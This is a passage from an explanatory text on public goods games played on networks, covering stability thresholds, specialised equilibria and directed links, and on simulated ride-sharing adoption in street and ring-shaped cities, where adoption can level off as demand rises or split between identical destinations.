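
δ < 1/|λmin|.

Above that threshold, at least one equilibrium includes someone who makes no effort, as does every stable equilibrium. Their proof uses a potential that has the same shape as the one for places and is a dome exactly when 1 + δλmin is positive. In equilibrium, the share of joiners at a place is v/(hs) minus 1/s times the sum of its neighbours' shares, cut off at 0 and 1. This is the effort rule with δ = 1/s, a different target and an upper limit, which is why the potentials are alike. Bramoullé et al. extend their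 theorem to upper limits and different targets, so it also gives the condition for places.

On the ring of four, the threshold for δ is one half. At δ = 0.6, everyone's effort in the uniform equilibrium is 1/(1 + 1.2), or about 0.45. If two opposite people raise their effort to 0.50, each of the others needs to provide only 1 − 0.6 × 1.00 = 0.40. The first two then provide 0.52, so the others drop to 0.376, and the first two rise to about 0.55. Each response is 1.2 times as far from the uniform level as the one before. Play ends at 1, 0, 1, 0, where each idle person receives 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, more than they want. This pattern is stable because a small drop in either contributor's effort still leaves the idle pair with enough. At δ = 0.4, each response would be only 0.8 times as far from the uniform level as the one before, and the disturbance would fade.

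The split also raises total effort slightly, from 1.82 to 2. Bramoullé et al. show that the potential at any equilibrium is half the total effort, so the equilibrium with the most effort also maximizes the potential. They prove that adding links or raising δ never increases this maximum total effort.

Stability depends only on the links among active people. An equilibrium in which the idle people have more than enough is stable if δ is below 1/|λmin| for the network without them. Idleness can therefore stabilise a network by splitting it into smaller pieces. In the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, the two contributors share no link, so a small change by one does not lead the other to adjust.

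### Idle because of position

Someone can also be idle without any symmetry breaking. In a star with one centre and three outer people, the threshold is 1/√3, or about 0.58, but the centre does nothing once δ reaches 1/3, because its three neighbours each provide 1. This is the only equilibrium for every δ from 1/3 up to 1, so chance doesn't determine who is idle. Preciado, Oh and Jadbabaie (2011) remark in *Analysis of Equilibria and Strategic Interaction in Complex Networks* that everyone is active below the threshold, but the star is a counterexample.

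The star also has a single equilibrium above the threshold, so the theorem's condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. It is both necessary and sufficient when everyone has the same number of neighbours. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *Provision of Public Goods on Networks*, found a condition that is necessary and sufficient on any network, if uniqueness has to hold whatever total each person wants. The table of influences, with 1s added on the diagonal, must be a P-matrix, meaning that its determinant is positive and stays positive after deleting any set of rows and the matching columns. When influence is equal in both directions, this is the same as the eigenvalue condition.

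The star shows the effect of the extra requirement. At δ = 0.7 there is one equilibrium when everyone wants 1, but there are three when the centre wants 1.8 and the others still want 1. Two of the three are stable. In one the centre provides 1.8 and the others nothing, and in the other the centre provides nothing and the others 1 each. In the unstable third, the centre provides about 0.64 and the others about 0.55 each. Past the threshold, then, a network may have a single outcome only because of how much each member happens to want.

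### Which networks split most easily

The lowest eigenvalue is large in size when people fall into two groups with many links between them and few within. The table gives both thresholds for some simple networks:

| Network | Mixture at each place is stable if s is above | Equal effort is stable if δ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 1 | 1 |
| Ring of five | 1.62 | 0.62 |
| Ring with an even number of nodes | 2 | 0.5 |
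| Two triangles with matching corners linked | 2 | 0.5 |
| Two groups of three, all links between groups | 3 | 0.33 |
| Very large street grid | 4 | 0.25 |

The two triangles and the two groups of three each have six nodes and nine links, with three neighbours per node. Bramoullé et al. use this pair to show that the arrangement of links matters as well as their number. If someone in the two-group network does a little more, all three neighbours cut back in full, because none of them are linked to each other. In the triangle network, two of the three neighbours are linked, so when one cuts back, the other has less reason to.

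They also show that if we divide n people into any two groups, |λmin| is at least 2(b − w)/n, where b is the number of links between the groups and w is the number within them. A division that puts most links between the groups therefore guarantees a large |λmin|. The same two-sidedness allowed individuals to differ from their neighbours, and here it determines how much home crowding a mixture needs.

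Adding contacts can make splitting easier or harder. Bramoullé et al. put 19 people on a circle and linked each to the nearest 2, 4, 6 and so on. The size of the lowest eigenvalue starts near 2, rises unevenly to about 4 when everyone has 14 neighbours, and falls to 1 when all are linked. Links between localities can also make splitting easier when the number of contacts stays the same. In another of their examples, eight firms form two local rings of four, and each firm gets one more link. If every new link goes to the other locality, equal research effort is stable only for δ below 0.33. If half the firms get an extra local link instead, the limit is about 0.45. For values in between, all firms do some research in the second network, while in the first some do research and the rest copy.

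These figures assume that the effects of neighbours add up. If people respond to the average of their neighbours instead, the relevant eigenvalue is that of a rescaled network and never falls below −1. The effort equilibrium is then unique for every δ below 1, however many links people have. In the model of places, home crowding only has to exceed the effect of the average neighbour for the uniform outcome to hold. Applying the theory to a city therefore requires knowing whether three busy neighbouring streets are worse than one.

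Real networks are often too large or too poorly mapped for an exact calculation. Preciado and colleagues estimate the lowest eigenvalue from counts of links, triangles and other small loops. One of their examples is part of Facebook with 2,404 people, 22,786 friendships and about 28 triangles per person. The method puts this network's lowest eigenvalue at −4.9 or below, so a single equilibrium is guaranteed only for values of δ no higher than about 0.2, even though friends of friends on Facebook are very often friends.

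### When one contributor is enough

At δ = 1, a neighbour's effort is as good as one's own. Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, found that every network then has a specialised equilibrium, in which some people contribute the full amount and the rest free-ride, contributing nothing. No two contributors can be neighbours, since either would stop. Every free-rider must have at least one contributing neighbour, since otherwise they would start contributing. A set of contributors with these two properties is called a maximal independent set, because it contains no links and adding anyone else would create one.

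We can easily find such a set by picking anyone as a contributor, ruling out that person's neighbours, and repeating this among those who remain until nobody is left. Different orders can give sets of very different sizes. In the star with five outer people, the set has one member if we pick the centre first and five if we start with an outer person.

Whether specialisation raises total welfare depends on how much people value the good beyond the amount they would provide themselves. On the ring of four, under equal sharing, each person provides 1/3 and enjoys 1. When two people contribute and the other two free-ride, total effort rises from 4/3 to 2, and each free-rider enjoys 2. If a unit of effort costs c, the specialised outcome has the higher total payoff when a second unit is worth more than c/3 to a free-rider. *Refinement of the Equilibrium of Public Goods Games over Networks* (2016)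 compares the two kinds of equilibrium on general networks and finds that the welfare of one specialised equilibrium approaches the maximum in a limiting case.

Bramoullé and Kranton conclude that specialisation benefits society when the contributors together have links to many people. In the star, the centre's contribution alone serves all six people. If the outer five contribute instead, the total contribution is five times as large, but only the centre benefits more.

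The arrangement in which only the centre contributes takes less total effort, but it is fragile. Suppose the centre's effort slips to 0.9 and the outer people respond before it recovers. Each provides the missing 0.1, so the centre now receives 0.5 and cuts its own effort to 0.5. The outer people then provide 0.5 each, which together is more than the centre wants, so the centre stops contributing and the outer five end up providing everything. When the outer five are the contributors, a slip by one of them still leaves the centre with more than it wants.

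A new link can also do harm, because it gives two contributors a reason to rely on each other. In two separate stars, each with a centre who contributes 1 unit and three outer people who contribute nothing, all eight people enjoy 1 unit at a total cost of 2c. If the centres become neighbours, they cannot both keep contributing. In the best remaining equilibrium, one centre contributes and the other's three outer neighbours contribute in its place, at a total cost of 4c. The idle centre now enjoys 4 units instead of 1. Unless those three extra units are worth at least 2c, the group is worse off. Bramoullé and Kranton therefore find that welfare can be higher when some links are missing.

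### How long it takes to settle

Misiak and Dziubiński studied how long play takes to settle when people respond one at a time in random order. They found the same stability threshold that Bramoullé et al. had found for gradual adjustment. Close to a stable equilibrium, the remaining distance is multiplied by about e^−(1 + δλmin) each round, where a round gives each person one turn on average and λmin is calculated from the links among active people. On the ring of four, the distance to the uniform state halves in about three and a half rounds at δ = 0.4 and in about 35 rounds at δ = 0.49. Just above the threshold, play can stay near the uniform state for a long time before moving away.

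The eigenvalues alone do not determine the speed. A star with four outer people has the same eigenvalues as a ring of four with one isolated person added. In simulations, the ring slowed down sharply near δ = 0.5, but the star did not, because its centre is idle once δ exceeds 1/4 and the outer people have no one left to react to.

Play can also appear to have settled when it has not. For example, five people in a row with δ at 0.99 have only one stable equilibrium, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. But early moves may leave the middle person idle between two active pairs, and each pair then slowly approaches an even split of about 0.5025 each. Meanwhile, the middle person may receive just over 1 from the two sides and stay idle. At the even split that total would be only 0.995, so the middle person eventually starts to contribute, the neighbours cut back, and the whole row moves towards the stable equilibrium.

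Misiak and Dziubiński call this a reshuffle. About 21 per cent of 10,000 simulated runs on the row of five converged slowly. They warn that a simulation that stops when changes become small can report the false equilibrium as final. On larger networks, one reshuffle can set off another, and they observed three in succession among 100 people with ten neighbours each. Someone who sees a stable-looking pattern of contributors on a real street can make the same mistake, and has far fewer rounds to observe.

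A network may also have many stable equilibria. For δ between about 0.62 and 1, the active people in any stable equilibrium form separate cliques, or groups whose members are all linked to one another. On a row, these can only be single people and pairs. The number of stable equilibria grows by about 24 per cent with each person added to the row, so a row of 100 has a huge number. Theory can then describe the local pattern, but only the order of moves determines which people are active.

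### When influence runs one way

Pollution control upstream helps people downstream, but not the reverse. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks*, extend the case of δ = 1 to such one-way links. In a specialised equilibrium, no contributor benefits from another, and every free-rider benefits from at least one contributor. Graph theorists call such a set of contributors a kernel.

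A specialised equilibrium always exists when links are mutual, but may not when they are one-way. Suppose that Ann benefits only from Ben's effort, Ben only from Carl's, and Carl only from Ann's. All-or-nothing contributions never settle here, for the same reason as in the earlier ring of three people who each want to differ from the next. The only equilibrium has all three providing one half. If each then jumps straight to the best response, a small deviation travels round the circle without shrinking, but it dies out if they all move only part of the way each time. Huang and colleagues prove that only specialised equilibria can be stable under best-response dynamics, so these three have no stable outcome under those dynamics.

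A network can lack a specialised equilibrium only if it contains a loop of one-way influence with an odd number of people. If each one-way link exists at random with a fixed probability, the chance that a specialised equilibrium exists approaches 1 as the network grows. Deciding whether a particular network has one is NP-complete.

Making a one-way link mutual never destroys a specialised equilibrium, because free-riders keep the contributors they had and contributors had no links to one another that could become mutual. It can also create new equilibria. In the example above, if Ben starts to benefit from Ann as well, Ann can contribute alone while Ben and Carl free-ride. The link between the two stars was different because it connected people who had no link before.

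Huang and colleagues show that a network with no loops has exactly one specialised equilibrium. For example, if identical towns lie along a river and each benefits only from the town just upstream, the first town has nobody to rely on and contributes, the second free-rides, the third contributes, and so on downstream. This is the same alternating pattern as on the ring of four, but here each town's place on the river determines its role, regardless of chance or the order of moves.

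## A simulated street network where sharing falls as demand rises

*Incentive-driven transition to high ride-sharing adoption* (Storch, Timme and Schröder, 2021) simulates a city in which a smaller fraction of people ask to share taxis as demand rises. This happens even though sharing should work best where demand is high, because it is easier to find two people going the same way when more are travelling at once. Each destination in the city is a place as defined earlier, with its own share of joiners. Joining here means requesting a shared ride, and someone who joins may still travel alone.

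### Twelve destinations and one origin

Six branches lead out from the city centre, each with one destination at distance 1 and another at distance 2, so the 12 destinations form an inner and an outer ring. Neighbouring destinations are about 1.05 apart along the inner ring and 2.09 apart along the outer ring. S people at the centre each order a car to a random destination at roughly the same time and choose between a single ride and a shared one.

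The company puts at most two people in a car. It pairs requests to share so as to minimise total driving, including each car's return to the centre. Sharing cuts the driving for two people going to the same outer destination from 8 units to 4. If their outer destinations are on neighbouring branches, a shared car drives about 6.1 units. If the branches are further apart, sharing saves nothing, because the shortest route between the destinations passes through the centre. The company therefore pairs people only within a branch or between neighbouring branches. The person with the shorter trip gets out first. If the trips are equally long, a coin toss decides the order.

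Compared with a single ride, a shared ride is worth

ε × direct distance − ξ × detour − ζ × distance ridden with a companion.

The first term is the discount, which grows with the length of the trip. The second is the nuisance of a detour, and the third is the inconvenience of sitting next to a stranger. In the main example ε is 0.2, or a fifth off the fare, and ξ and ζ are both 0.3, values that are assumed rather than measured from real passengers.

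For someone going to the outer ring, the discount is worth 0.4. The rest depends on who else gets in:

| Companion | Own detour | Distance together | Gain over a single ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Inner ring, same branch | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Same destination | 0 | 2 | −0.20 |
| Inner ring, neighbouring branch | 1.05 | 1 | −0.21 |
| Outer ring, neighbouring branch, own stop first | 0 | 2 | −0.20 |
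| Outer ring, neighbouring branch, own stop second | 2.09 | 2 | −0.83 |

### Why people want the discount without the companion

In the table, passengers do best when they agree to share but ride alone, because passengers in the model get the discount whether or not the company finds them a companion. Many real services have worked this way. Storch and colleagues quote a rider who feels "like a genius" whenever a shared ride turns out to be private.

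This makes the choice an anti-coordination game. If two people going to the same outer destination both join, each gets −0.2. If only one joins, that person gets 0.4. Anyone who books a single ride gets 0 whatever the other person does. In the mixed equilibrium, each joins with probability 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. As in the crowd of 100, the effect comes entirely from crowding.

When two people with outer destinations on neighbouring branches both join, the possible detour lowers the average payoff to about −0.51, and the joining probability in the mixed equilibrium falls to about 0.44. Sharing with someone on a neighbouring branch therefore pays less than sharing with someone on the same branch.

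That difference is enough to make a uniform state unstable. The six branches form a ring, and on an even-numbered ring a uniform mixture is stable only if crowding within a branch is more than twice as strong as crowding from one neighbouring branch. If only two people travel at a time, the penalty for an outer-ring user is 0.9 from companions on the same branch (0.6 from one destination and 0.3 from the other) and about 1.53 from those on a neighbouring branch. The ratio is therefore about 0.6 for an outer-ring user. It is about 0.8 for an inner-ring user, and both are far below 2.

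### From two users to thirty

Storch and colleagues find the equilibrium with replicator dynamics. They start every destination at 1 per cent adoption. At each step they play 100 random games per destination, average the gain from joining, and adjust the destination's adoption rate accordingly. They run at least 20,000 steps and average the last 1,000. All the runs start from almost no sharing, so they do not test whether a city that began with everyone sharing would settle in the same state.

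With two users, everyone joins. The other user is equally likely to be going to any of the 12 destinations, and only six of these allow a match, so a joiner rides alone half the time even with full adoption. Averaged over all 12 cases, joining gives a gain of about 0.07 for outer-ring users and 0.02 for inner-ring users. Both gains are positive, so nobody does better by booking a single ride.

With four users, three of the six branches join completely and the three between them drop out. People on the joining branches never suffer a detour, because the only companions the company can find for them live along the same road. Someone on one of the other branches who tried to join would have joiners on both sides and probably a detour. Working through the possible companions gives these approximate gains from joining:

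| | Joining branch | Non-joining branch |
|---|---|---|
| Outer destination | 0.21 | −0.06 |
| Inner destination | 0.08 | −0.02 |

This is an equilibrium, even though the branches are identical in length, demand and preferences. Swapping the two groups would give an equally good equilibrium. Random differences in the sampled games break the symmetry by determining which three branches join.

With three users, the company can pair at most two, so one always rides alone and still gets the discount. On average, a joiner has a companion at most two-thirds of the time. The expected inconvenience is therefore at most 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.2 per unit of distance, which the discount just covers if there are no detours. People keep joining in the hope of riding alone. With four users, the company can often pair everyone, so that hope mostly disappears. Storch and colleagues treat the resulting kink in their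 adoption curve as an artefact of small numbers and two-person cars.

At 12 users the alternating pattern is still visible, but even in the branches where users join, not all of them do. If everybody there joined, a companion would be so likely that the discount would not cover the expected inconvenience. Adoption therefore falls until the two balance, with some users at these destinations joining and others not. At 30 users the same balance holds at a lower level of adoption. The number of shared rides stays about constant while the number of people who could share keeps growing.

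### Why the number of joiners levels off

A simple calculation for a single destination illustrates where the ceiling comes from. It leaves out detours and neighbouring destinations, and it does not reproduce the simulated numbers.

Suppose a companion always rides the whole way. A person who joins then gains 0.2 per unit of distance and loses 0.3 if the company finds a match, so people are indifferent when the chance of a match is 0.2/0.3 = 2/3. Suppose also that the number of other joiners follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, the usual model for independent requests at random times. How large can m get before the chance of a match reaches 2/3?

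The company pairs as many joiners as it can. With an even number of joiners, all of them get a companion. With an odd number, one is left over, and each is equally likely to be that one. If there are N others and N is even, the chance of riding alone is therefore 1/(N + 1), and if N is odd it is zero. Averaging over the Poisson distribution gives

chance of riding alone = (1 − e^(−2m)) / (2m).

This equals 1/3 when m is about 1.41. As in the crowd of 100, adoption settles where people are indifferent between joining and not joining, so the number of joiners stays near 1.4 however many people travel. The share of people who join therefore falls roughly in inverse proportion to demand, from 28 per cent when an average of five others are going to the same place to about 3 per cent when 50 are.

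The ceiling depends on the discount. Keeping inconvenience at 0.3, the same formula gives:

| Discount | Average number of other joiners at the ceiling | Adoption with 5 other travellers | With 50 | With 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.4 | 28% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 3.0 | 60% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 0.29 | 15 | 100% | 30% | 3% |
| 0.299 | 150 | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| 0.30 or more | none | 100% | 100% | 100% |

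### The jump to full sharing

At 500 travellers, raising the discount from 0.29 to 0.30 takes adoption from 3 per cent to everyone, but at five travellers the same increase changes nothing. Storch and colleagues found this kind of transition in the full street network. If the discount is below the inconvenience, the number of joiners levels off and their share falls towards zero as demand grows. If it is above, everyone joins once there are enough travellers to make detours rare. At finite demand there is a range of partial adoption in between, with alternating branches, which shrinks as demand grows. In the limit of unlimited demand, adoption jumps from almost nobody to everybody when the discount equals the inconvenience.

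With unlimited demand and full sharing, the company can always find two people with the same destination, so shared rides need no detours. The gain from joining is then (ε − ζ) × direct distance.

The paper's supplement states that, in this limit, full adoption is a stable equilibrium if and only if the discount exceeds the inconvenience. The printed proof covers only one direction, assuming full adoption and deducing that the discount must exceed the inconvenience. The converse follows from the same formula, which gives a positive gain from sharing whenever the discount ε is above the inconvenience ζ, so nobody in a city where everybody shares wants to stop. This does not prove that a city starting from low adoption will reach full adoption, or that no other stable state exists. The evidence for those two points comes from the simulations.

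The paper suggests that a moderate rise in the discount could have a disproportionately large effect. That holds for people close to the threshold. But in the table above, raising the discount from 0.20 to 0.25 at high demand doubles the number of people who choose to share and still leaves almost everyone taking single rides.

### Uneven demand and other starting points

The twelve simulated destinations were equally popular, unlike those in a real city. Storch and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with four kinds of uneven demand, each making some destinations twice as popular as others.

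Chance still determined which branches joined when either the inner or the outer ring was more popular, but the difference in popularity changed the order in which destinations stopped sharing as demand grew. Adoption fell from the inside outwards when the inner ring was more popular, and from the outside inwards when the outer ring was.

When every second branch was more popular, the popular branches adopted sharing and the quiet ones stopped. The alternating pattern looks the same on a map, but it no longer counts as symmetry breaking because the difference in popularity determines which branches share. In the fourth arrangement, the popular destination was on the outer ring of one branch and the inner ring of the next. The branches with popular outer destinations adopted sharing. Longer trips earn larger discounts, so adoption on those branches adjusts faster and rises before it can on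 neighbouring branches.

Moving the origin from the centre to the northern edge had a similar effect. Passengers going towards the centre always get out first, so they suffer no detour and mostly share, unlike passengers going beyond it. The remaining destinations gradually settle into an alternating pattern as demand grows. A map of uneven adoption can therefore combine differences fixed by geography with others that could have gone either way, and we can't tell them apart from one map.

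People also misjudge how good a shared ride will be. To allow for this, Storch and colleagues multiplied each ride's payoff by a random factor. The adoption paths became noisier, but their averages did not change even when the noise was large, because users in the model respond to averages over many rides.

### Other ways of pairing passengers

In the main model, the company pairs people only if sharing saves distance. Storch and colleagues also tried two alternatives. In one, the company pairs requests in the order they arrive, whatever the destinations. In the other, it collects all the requests, then finds the most profitable pairing, but pairs people even if sharing saves no distance.

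Low, partial and full sharing all appeared under both rules, but the threshold moved. Long detours can now happen even when demand is very high, so the discount has to cover the expected detour as well as the inconvenience. As demand rose, people travelling in a single direction kept joining, instead of people on alternate branches, because joiners on any other branch could end up in the same car and cause a long detour. The alternating pattern therefore depends partly on how the company pairs people, while the ceiling on the number of joiners is less sensitive to it.

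All these checks still assume that everybody leaves from one point, no car carries more than two passengers, there are always enough cars, and the total number of travellers does not depend on the price.

### When people differ in how much they mind company

Another set of runs had three types of users, with inconvenience weights of 0.175, 0.225 and 0.275, and a discount of 0.2. Only the first type considers the discount worth the inconvenience of a companion. At low demand everyone joined. As demand rose, the third type stopped joining first and then the second, while the first type always joined.

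The single-destination calculation shows roughly when this happens if each type makes up a third of travellers. The third type starts to give up sharing when there are about 1.8 other travellers on average, and has stopped entirely by 2.7. The second type starts to give up at about 6.8 and has stopped entirely by 13.5. Overall adoption therefore falls from 100 per cent to two-thirds, levels off, and then falls to one-third. As the number of people who do not mind company grows, a companion becomes almost certain, so those who do mind stop sharing.

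In the final state, each person either always joins or never joins, depending on their tastes. The overall share of joiners is about the same as if everybody joined a third of the time. This is a third way to get partial adoption, besides randomising and symmetry breaking, and it requires no interaction between places. If nobody belonged to the first type, the number of joiners would level off as before.

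Differences in taste also make averages misleading. Storch and colleagues combined 600 simulated origins with different levels of demand and different mixtures of the three types, chosen so that the ratio of discount to inconvenience averaged 1.05. At that ratio, an average user should always join, but fewer than 60 per cent of users had a discount large enough to join regardless of what others did, and at some busy origins the number of joiners levelled off. The combined results resembled the trip records from New York and Chicago that the paper also analyses. They showed no sharp jump, because each type has its own threshold and a small increase in the discount affects only the people near theirs.

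### Later models that disagree

Several later simulations reach the opposite conclusion about demand, and the reason is usually easy to find in their assumptions.

Keil, Creutzig and Molkenthin (2024), in *Ride-pooling adoption model for CO2 emission estimation*, used figures for Berlin and found that peak adoption rises with total demand. In their model, passengers split the cost of running the vehicle. A minibus costs €9.90 for an average trip, so five passengers pay €1.98 each and ten pay €0.99 each. Joining gets cheaper as more people join, so the actions are strategic complements. The model leaves out privacy and comfort, which is a major omission because the average vehicle carries 20 to 40 people at the fleet size with the lowest emissions. Their equation can also have several solutions for the same fleet, as games with strategic complements often do, and Keil, Creutzig and Molkenthin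 always use the one with the most passengers.

*Spatiotemporal variability of ride-pooling potential* (Shulika, Bujak and colleagues, 2023) is a closer comparison, because its passengers do dislike riding with others. The researchers divided 1.5 million Manhattan taxi trips into about 9,000 half-hour batches and looked for groups who would all prefer sharing to riding alone. The average number of people per car rose with demand, quickly at first and then more slowly.

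Two assumptions account for the difference. First, passengers see the match before they accept it and get the discount only if they share, so a larger crowd gives them more options and can never force a bad companion on them. Second, they mind company much less. Shulika and colleagues assume a fare of $1.38 per kilometre, a speed of 21.6 km/h and time worth $11.60 an hour, and count an hour in a shared car as 1.3 hours. The discomfort of riding with a stranger is then equivalent to about 12 per cent of the fare, compared with 30 per cent in the street network. They tried discounts of 20 to 32 per cent, all well above 12 per cent, so the street-network model would also predict full sharing at high demand with these numbers. The results therefore differ largely because of how much passengers are assumed to mind a stranger in the car, and neither simulation can show which assumption is right.

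The share of people who pool rides can also fall because vehicles run short. Laupichler, Andre and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Dynamic Ride-Pooling Simulation*, simulated up to 25 million trips in Los Angeles with a fixed number of vehicles and varied the share of the population willing to consider pooling. With large fleets, up to 37 per cent of all travellers chose a pooled ride. With 50,000 vehicles or fewer, the number of passengers grew only slowly as more people became interested, and the share of them who chose pooling dropped sharply. When vehicles are short, waits and detours grow, and people choose other transport. At 125,000 vehicles, for example, the average time in the car was up to 68 per cent longer than a direct trip, compared with at most 18 per cent at 500,000. The result looks much like the ceiling in the street network, but a larger fleet would raise adoption in Los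 Angeles, whereas the street network already has all the cars it needs.

None of these three models tests whether identical destinations settle at different levels of sharing. Keil and colleagues work with average adoption across a whole city, Shulika and colleagues start from trips that already differ, and Laupichler and colleagues compare urban with rural areas. Support for this split comes from the original research group. Their work includes *Spontaneous symmetry breaking in ride-sharing adoption dynamics* (Wolf, Storch and colleagues, 2021), which models a ring-shaped city where detours alone are enough to push users towards opposite choices.

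### Paying only for rides that people share

The company chooses to offer the discount for riding alone. Karaenke, Schiffer and Waldherr (2021), in *The Customer is Always Right*, point out that companies lose money on every passenger they fail to match. To limit the loss, companies accept longer detours and worse matches, which puts people off joining. With fewer joiners, the matches get even worse. This feedback is the opposite of the one in the street network, because here each extra joiner helps the others by giving the company more pairs to choose from.

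They propose that passengers state how much their time is worth and, only when they share, get a discount large enough to cover their own loss from sharing. They prove that joining is then weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than booking a single ride, whatever other people do. A passenger who joins but isn't matched pays the normal fare and gains nothing, and one who is matched is no worse off. No one has a reason to avoid the places where others join, so the anti-coordination game disappears.

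The size of the discount matters as much as the condition attached to it. Suppose the street network kept its 20 per cent discount but paid it only for rides with a companion. Inner-ring users would lose more from riding with any companion than they would gain from the discount, so they would not choose to share. Outer-ring users could then share only with one another and would lose at least 0.2 each time, so they would not choose to share either.

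## A ring-shaped city where identical users split

The street-network simulations left open whether a city where everybody already shares would stay that way. Wolf, Storch and colleagues (2021) answer this for a simpler, ring-shaped city in *Spontaneous symmetry breaking in ride-sharing adoption*. With enough users, the city can have two stable outcomes under the same conditions, and the starting level of adoption determines which one it reaches.

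### A circle of destinations

Every trip starts at the centre of a circle of radius 1 and ends on the circle, so all direct trips have the same length. N people order a car at about the same time, each to a random destination, and choose between a single ride and a shared one. As in the street network, people who choose to share get the discount even if they ride alone, and the company puts at most two people in a car, pairing them to minimise total driving.

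A coin toss decides who gets out first. The car then drives straight to the second destination, so the second passenger's detour equals the distance between the two destinations, which is 2 sin(α/2) when they are separated by an angle α. Unlike in the street network, passengers don't mind riding with someone else, so the detour is the only drawback of sharing.

Measured in units of the discount, the gain from joining is

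1 − β × expected detour.

The weight β (beta) measures the cost of a detour relative to the discount. At β = 3, a detour as long as the direct trip costs three times what the discount is worth. Doubling the discount halves β.

Adoption at each destination follows replicator dynamics. The simulations use 360 destinations and estimate the gain at each one from 1,000 random games per step.

### Two users

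With two users, a joiner has a companion only if the other person joins too. Because of the coin toss, the expected detour with a companion is half the distance between the destinations, or sin(α/2). Its average around the circle is 2/π, about 0.64. If a share p of users joins at every destination, the gain from joining is therefore 1 − 2βp/π, which is zero at

p* = π/(2β).

When β is below π/2 (about 1.57), joining is worthwhile even if everybody joins, so everybody does. At β = 3, p* is about 0.52.

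Suppose adoption then rises by one percentage point at every destination. The gain from joining falls from zero to about −0.019 everywhere, and adoption drops back. If instead adoption rises by one point at the top of the circle, falls by one point at the bottom, and changes smoothly in between, someone travelling to the top has more potential companions close by, who cause short detours, and fewer on the far side, who cause long ones. The gain rises to about 0.006 at the top, so adoption there keeps climbing, and falls by the same amount at the bottom, where adoption keeps dropping.

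Wolf and colleagues calculate the growth rate for any wave-shaped disturbance with k peaks around the circle:

growth rate = (1 − p*)/(4k² − 1).

At β = 3 this gives:

| Disturbance | Growth rate | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift (k = 0) | −0.48 | Halves every 1.5 units of time |
| One peak | 0.16 | Doubles every 4.4 |
| Two peaks | 0.032 | Doubles every 22 |
| Three peaks | 0.014 | Doubles every 51 |

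Only the uniform shift has a negative rate, so the uniform state is unstable for every β above π/2. This agrees with the general stability condition, which requires enough crowding within each place. Here there is none, because two people going to the same place cause each other no detour.

Random noise in the sampled games includes disturbances of every kind, but the one with a single peak grows five times as fast as the next fastest and soon dominates. In the simulation at β = 3, adoption rose on one side of the ring and fell on the other until users in one arc always asked to share and the rest never did. The arc could have formed anywhere on the ring, since only noise distinguishes one position from another.

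The width of the arc follows from the person at its edge, who must be indifferent. If θ is the angle that the arc covers, this requires

θ = 2 arccos(1 − π/β).

The split changes total adoption as well as its location:

| β | Adoption in the unstable uniform state | Adoption after the split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 98.2% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 78.5% | 69.3% |
| 3 | 52.4% | 51.5% |
| 6 | 26.2% | 34.2% |
| 10 | 15.7% | 25.9% |

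At β = 3, the split hardly affects the total, but it makes asking to share much better for some people than for others who are otherwise identical. Someone going to the middle of the arc gains about 0.41 by asking to share, while someone going to the opposite side would lose about 0.38.

### Why the sharers form one block

The version published in 2022, *Spontaneous symmetry breaking in ride-sharing adoption dynamics*, measures how a small rise in adoption at one destination affects the gain from joining elsewhere. With two users, the effect is proportional to the expected detour that a companion going there would cause:

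| Angle between the destinations | Expected detour |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0 |
| 30° | 0.26 |
| 90° | 0.71 |
| 180° | 1.00 |

A new sharer therefore barely affects people with nearby destinations but strongly deters people with distant ones. Physicists call this long-range inhibition. The nearby users benefit only indirectly, when the distant users give up sharing, because riding with them would have caused the longest detours. More nearby users then join, which deters the distant ones further.

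Sharing and non-sharing branches alternated in the street network. The pattern on the ring is different because different people can end up in the same car. Two single rides on the ring take 4 units of driving, including the returns. A shared ride takes 2 units plus the distance between the destinations, which is at most 2. Sharing therefore never adds to the company's driving, and the company will pair people even from opposite sides of the ring. In the street network, it never pairs people from distant branches, so only people on adjacent branches cause each other detours. A sharer therefore does best when non-sharers are next door in the street network but far away on the ring.

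The ring behaves like the streets if the matching rule changes. Suppose there are two users and the company pairs them only if their destinations are within 90 degrees of each other. With this limit, the stability calculation shows that a one-peak disturbance now fades, and that a three-peak disturbance grows fastest once β is high enough to prevent full sharing. The ring would start to divide into three sharing blocks separated by three non-sharing blocks.

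With the same people and the same discount, sharing could therefore concentrate in one large district or several small ones, depending on the company's matching rule.

### Sixteen users and two stable outcomes

Wolf and colleagues also simulated 16 users from two starting points with the same β. When adoption started at 0.1 to 0.2 per cent everywhere, it rose at first, and then a single sharing arc formed and settled without covering the full circle. When adoption started at about 95 per cent everywhere, it quickly rose to full sharing and stayed there.

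Full sharing can last because the company can find good matches when many people share. If all 16 people share and their destinations are evenly spaced, 22.5 degrees apart, the company can pair each person with a neighbour on the circle. The expected detour is then about 0.20, less than a third of the 0.64 for two random sharers, and sharing would be worthwhile for any β up to about 5. Real requests are unevenly spaced, so these figures would differ, but good matches are still easier to find when many people share.

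The partial state can last because anyone who joins from far outside the arc has no other sharers nearby. Any companion the company finds for them is going to the arc, so the detour is long.

The arc grows only if the person just outside its edge wants to join. While the arc is narrow, widening it makes joining less attractive to the next person along, and at some width that person is indifferent and the arc stops growing. When the arc is much wider, its two ends are close enough on the far side of the circle for the company to pair people across the gap. Widening the arc further then shortens the expected detour at the edge, so the arc keeps growing until it closes.

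There is therefore a tipping width between the stable arc and the full circle. An arc wider than this grows until everybody shares, and a narrower one shrinks back to the stable width. Too many pairings are possible to calculate these widths by hand, so Wolf and colleagues estimated the detour at the edge from 100 million random combinations of destinations and choices.

The result depends on how much a detour costs relative to the discount:

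| β | Starting with little sharing | Starting near full sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Everyone shares | Everyone shares |
| Intermediate | One arc shares | Everyone shares |
| High | One arc shares | One arc shares |

The system is bistable in the intermediate range. With two users this range does not exist, because the arc reaches the full circle as β falls to π/2, the same value at which full sharing becomes stable. With more users, detours are shorter, so full sharing remains stable at higher values of β. The bistable range also widens. Higher demand therefore makes universal sharing easier to sustain, but it also widens the range of discounts at which a city that starts with few sharers will not reach it.

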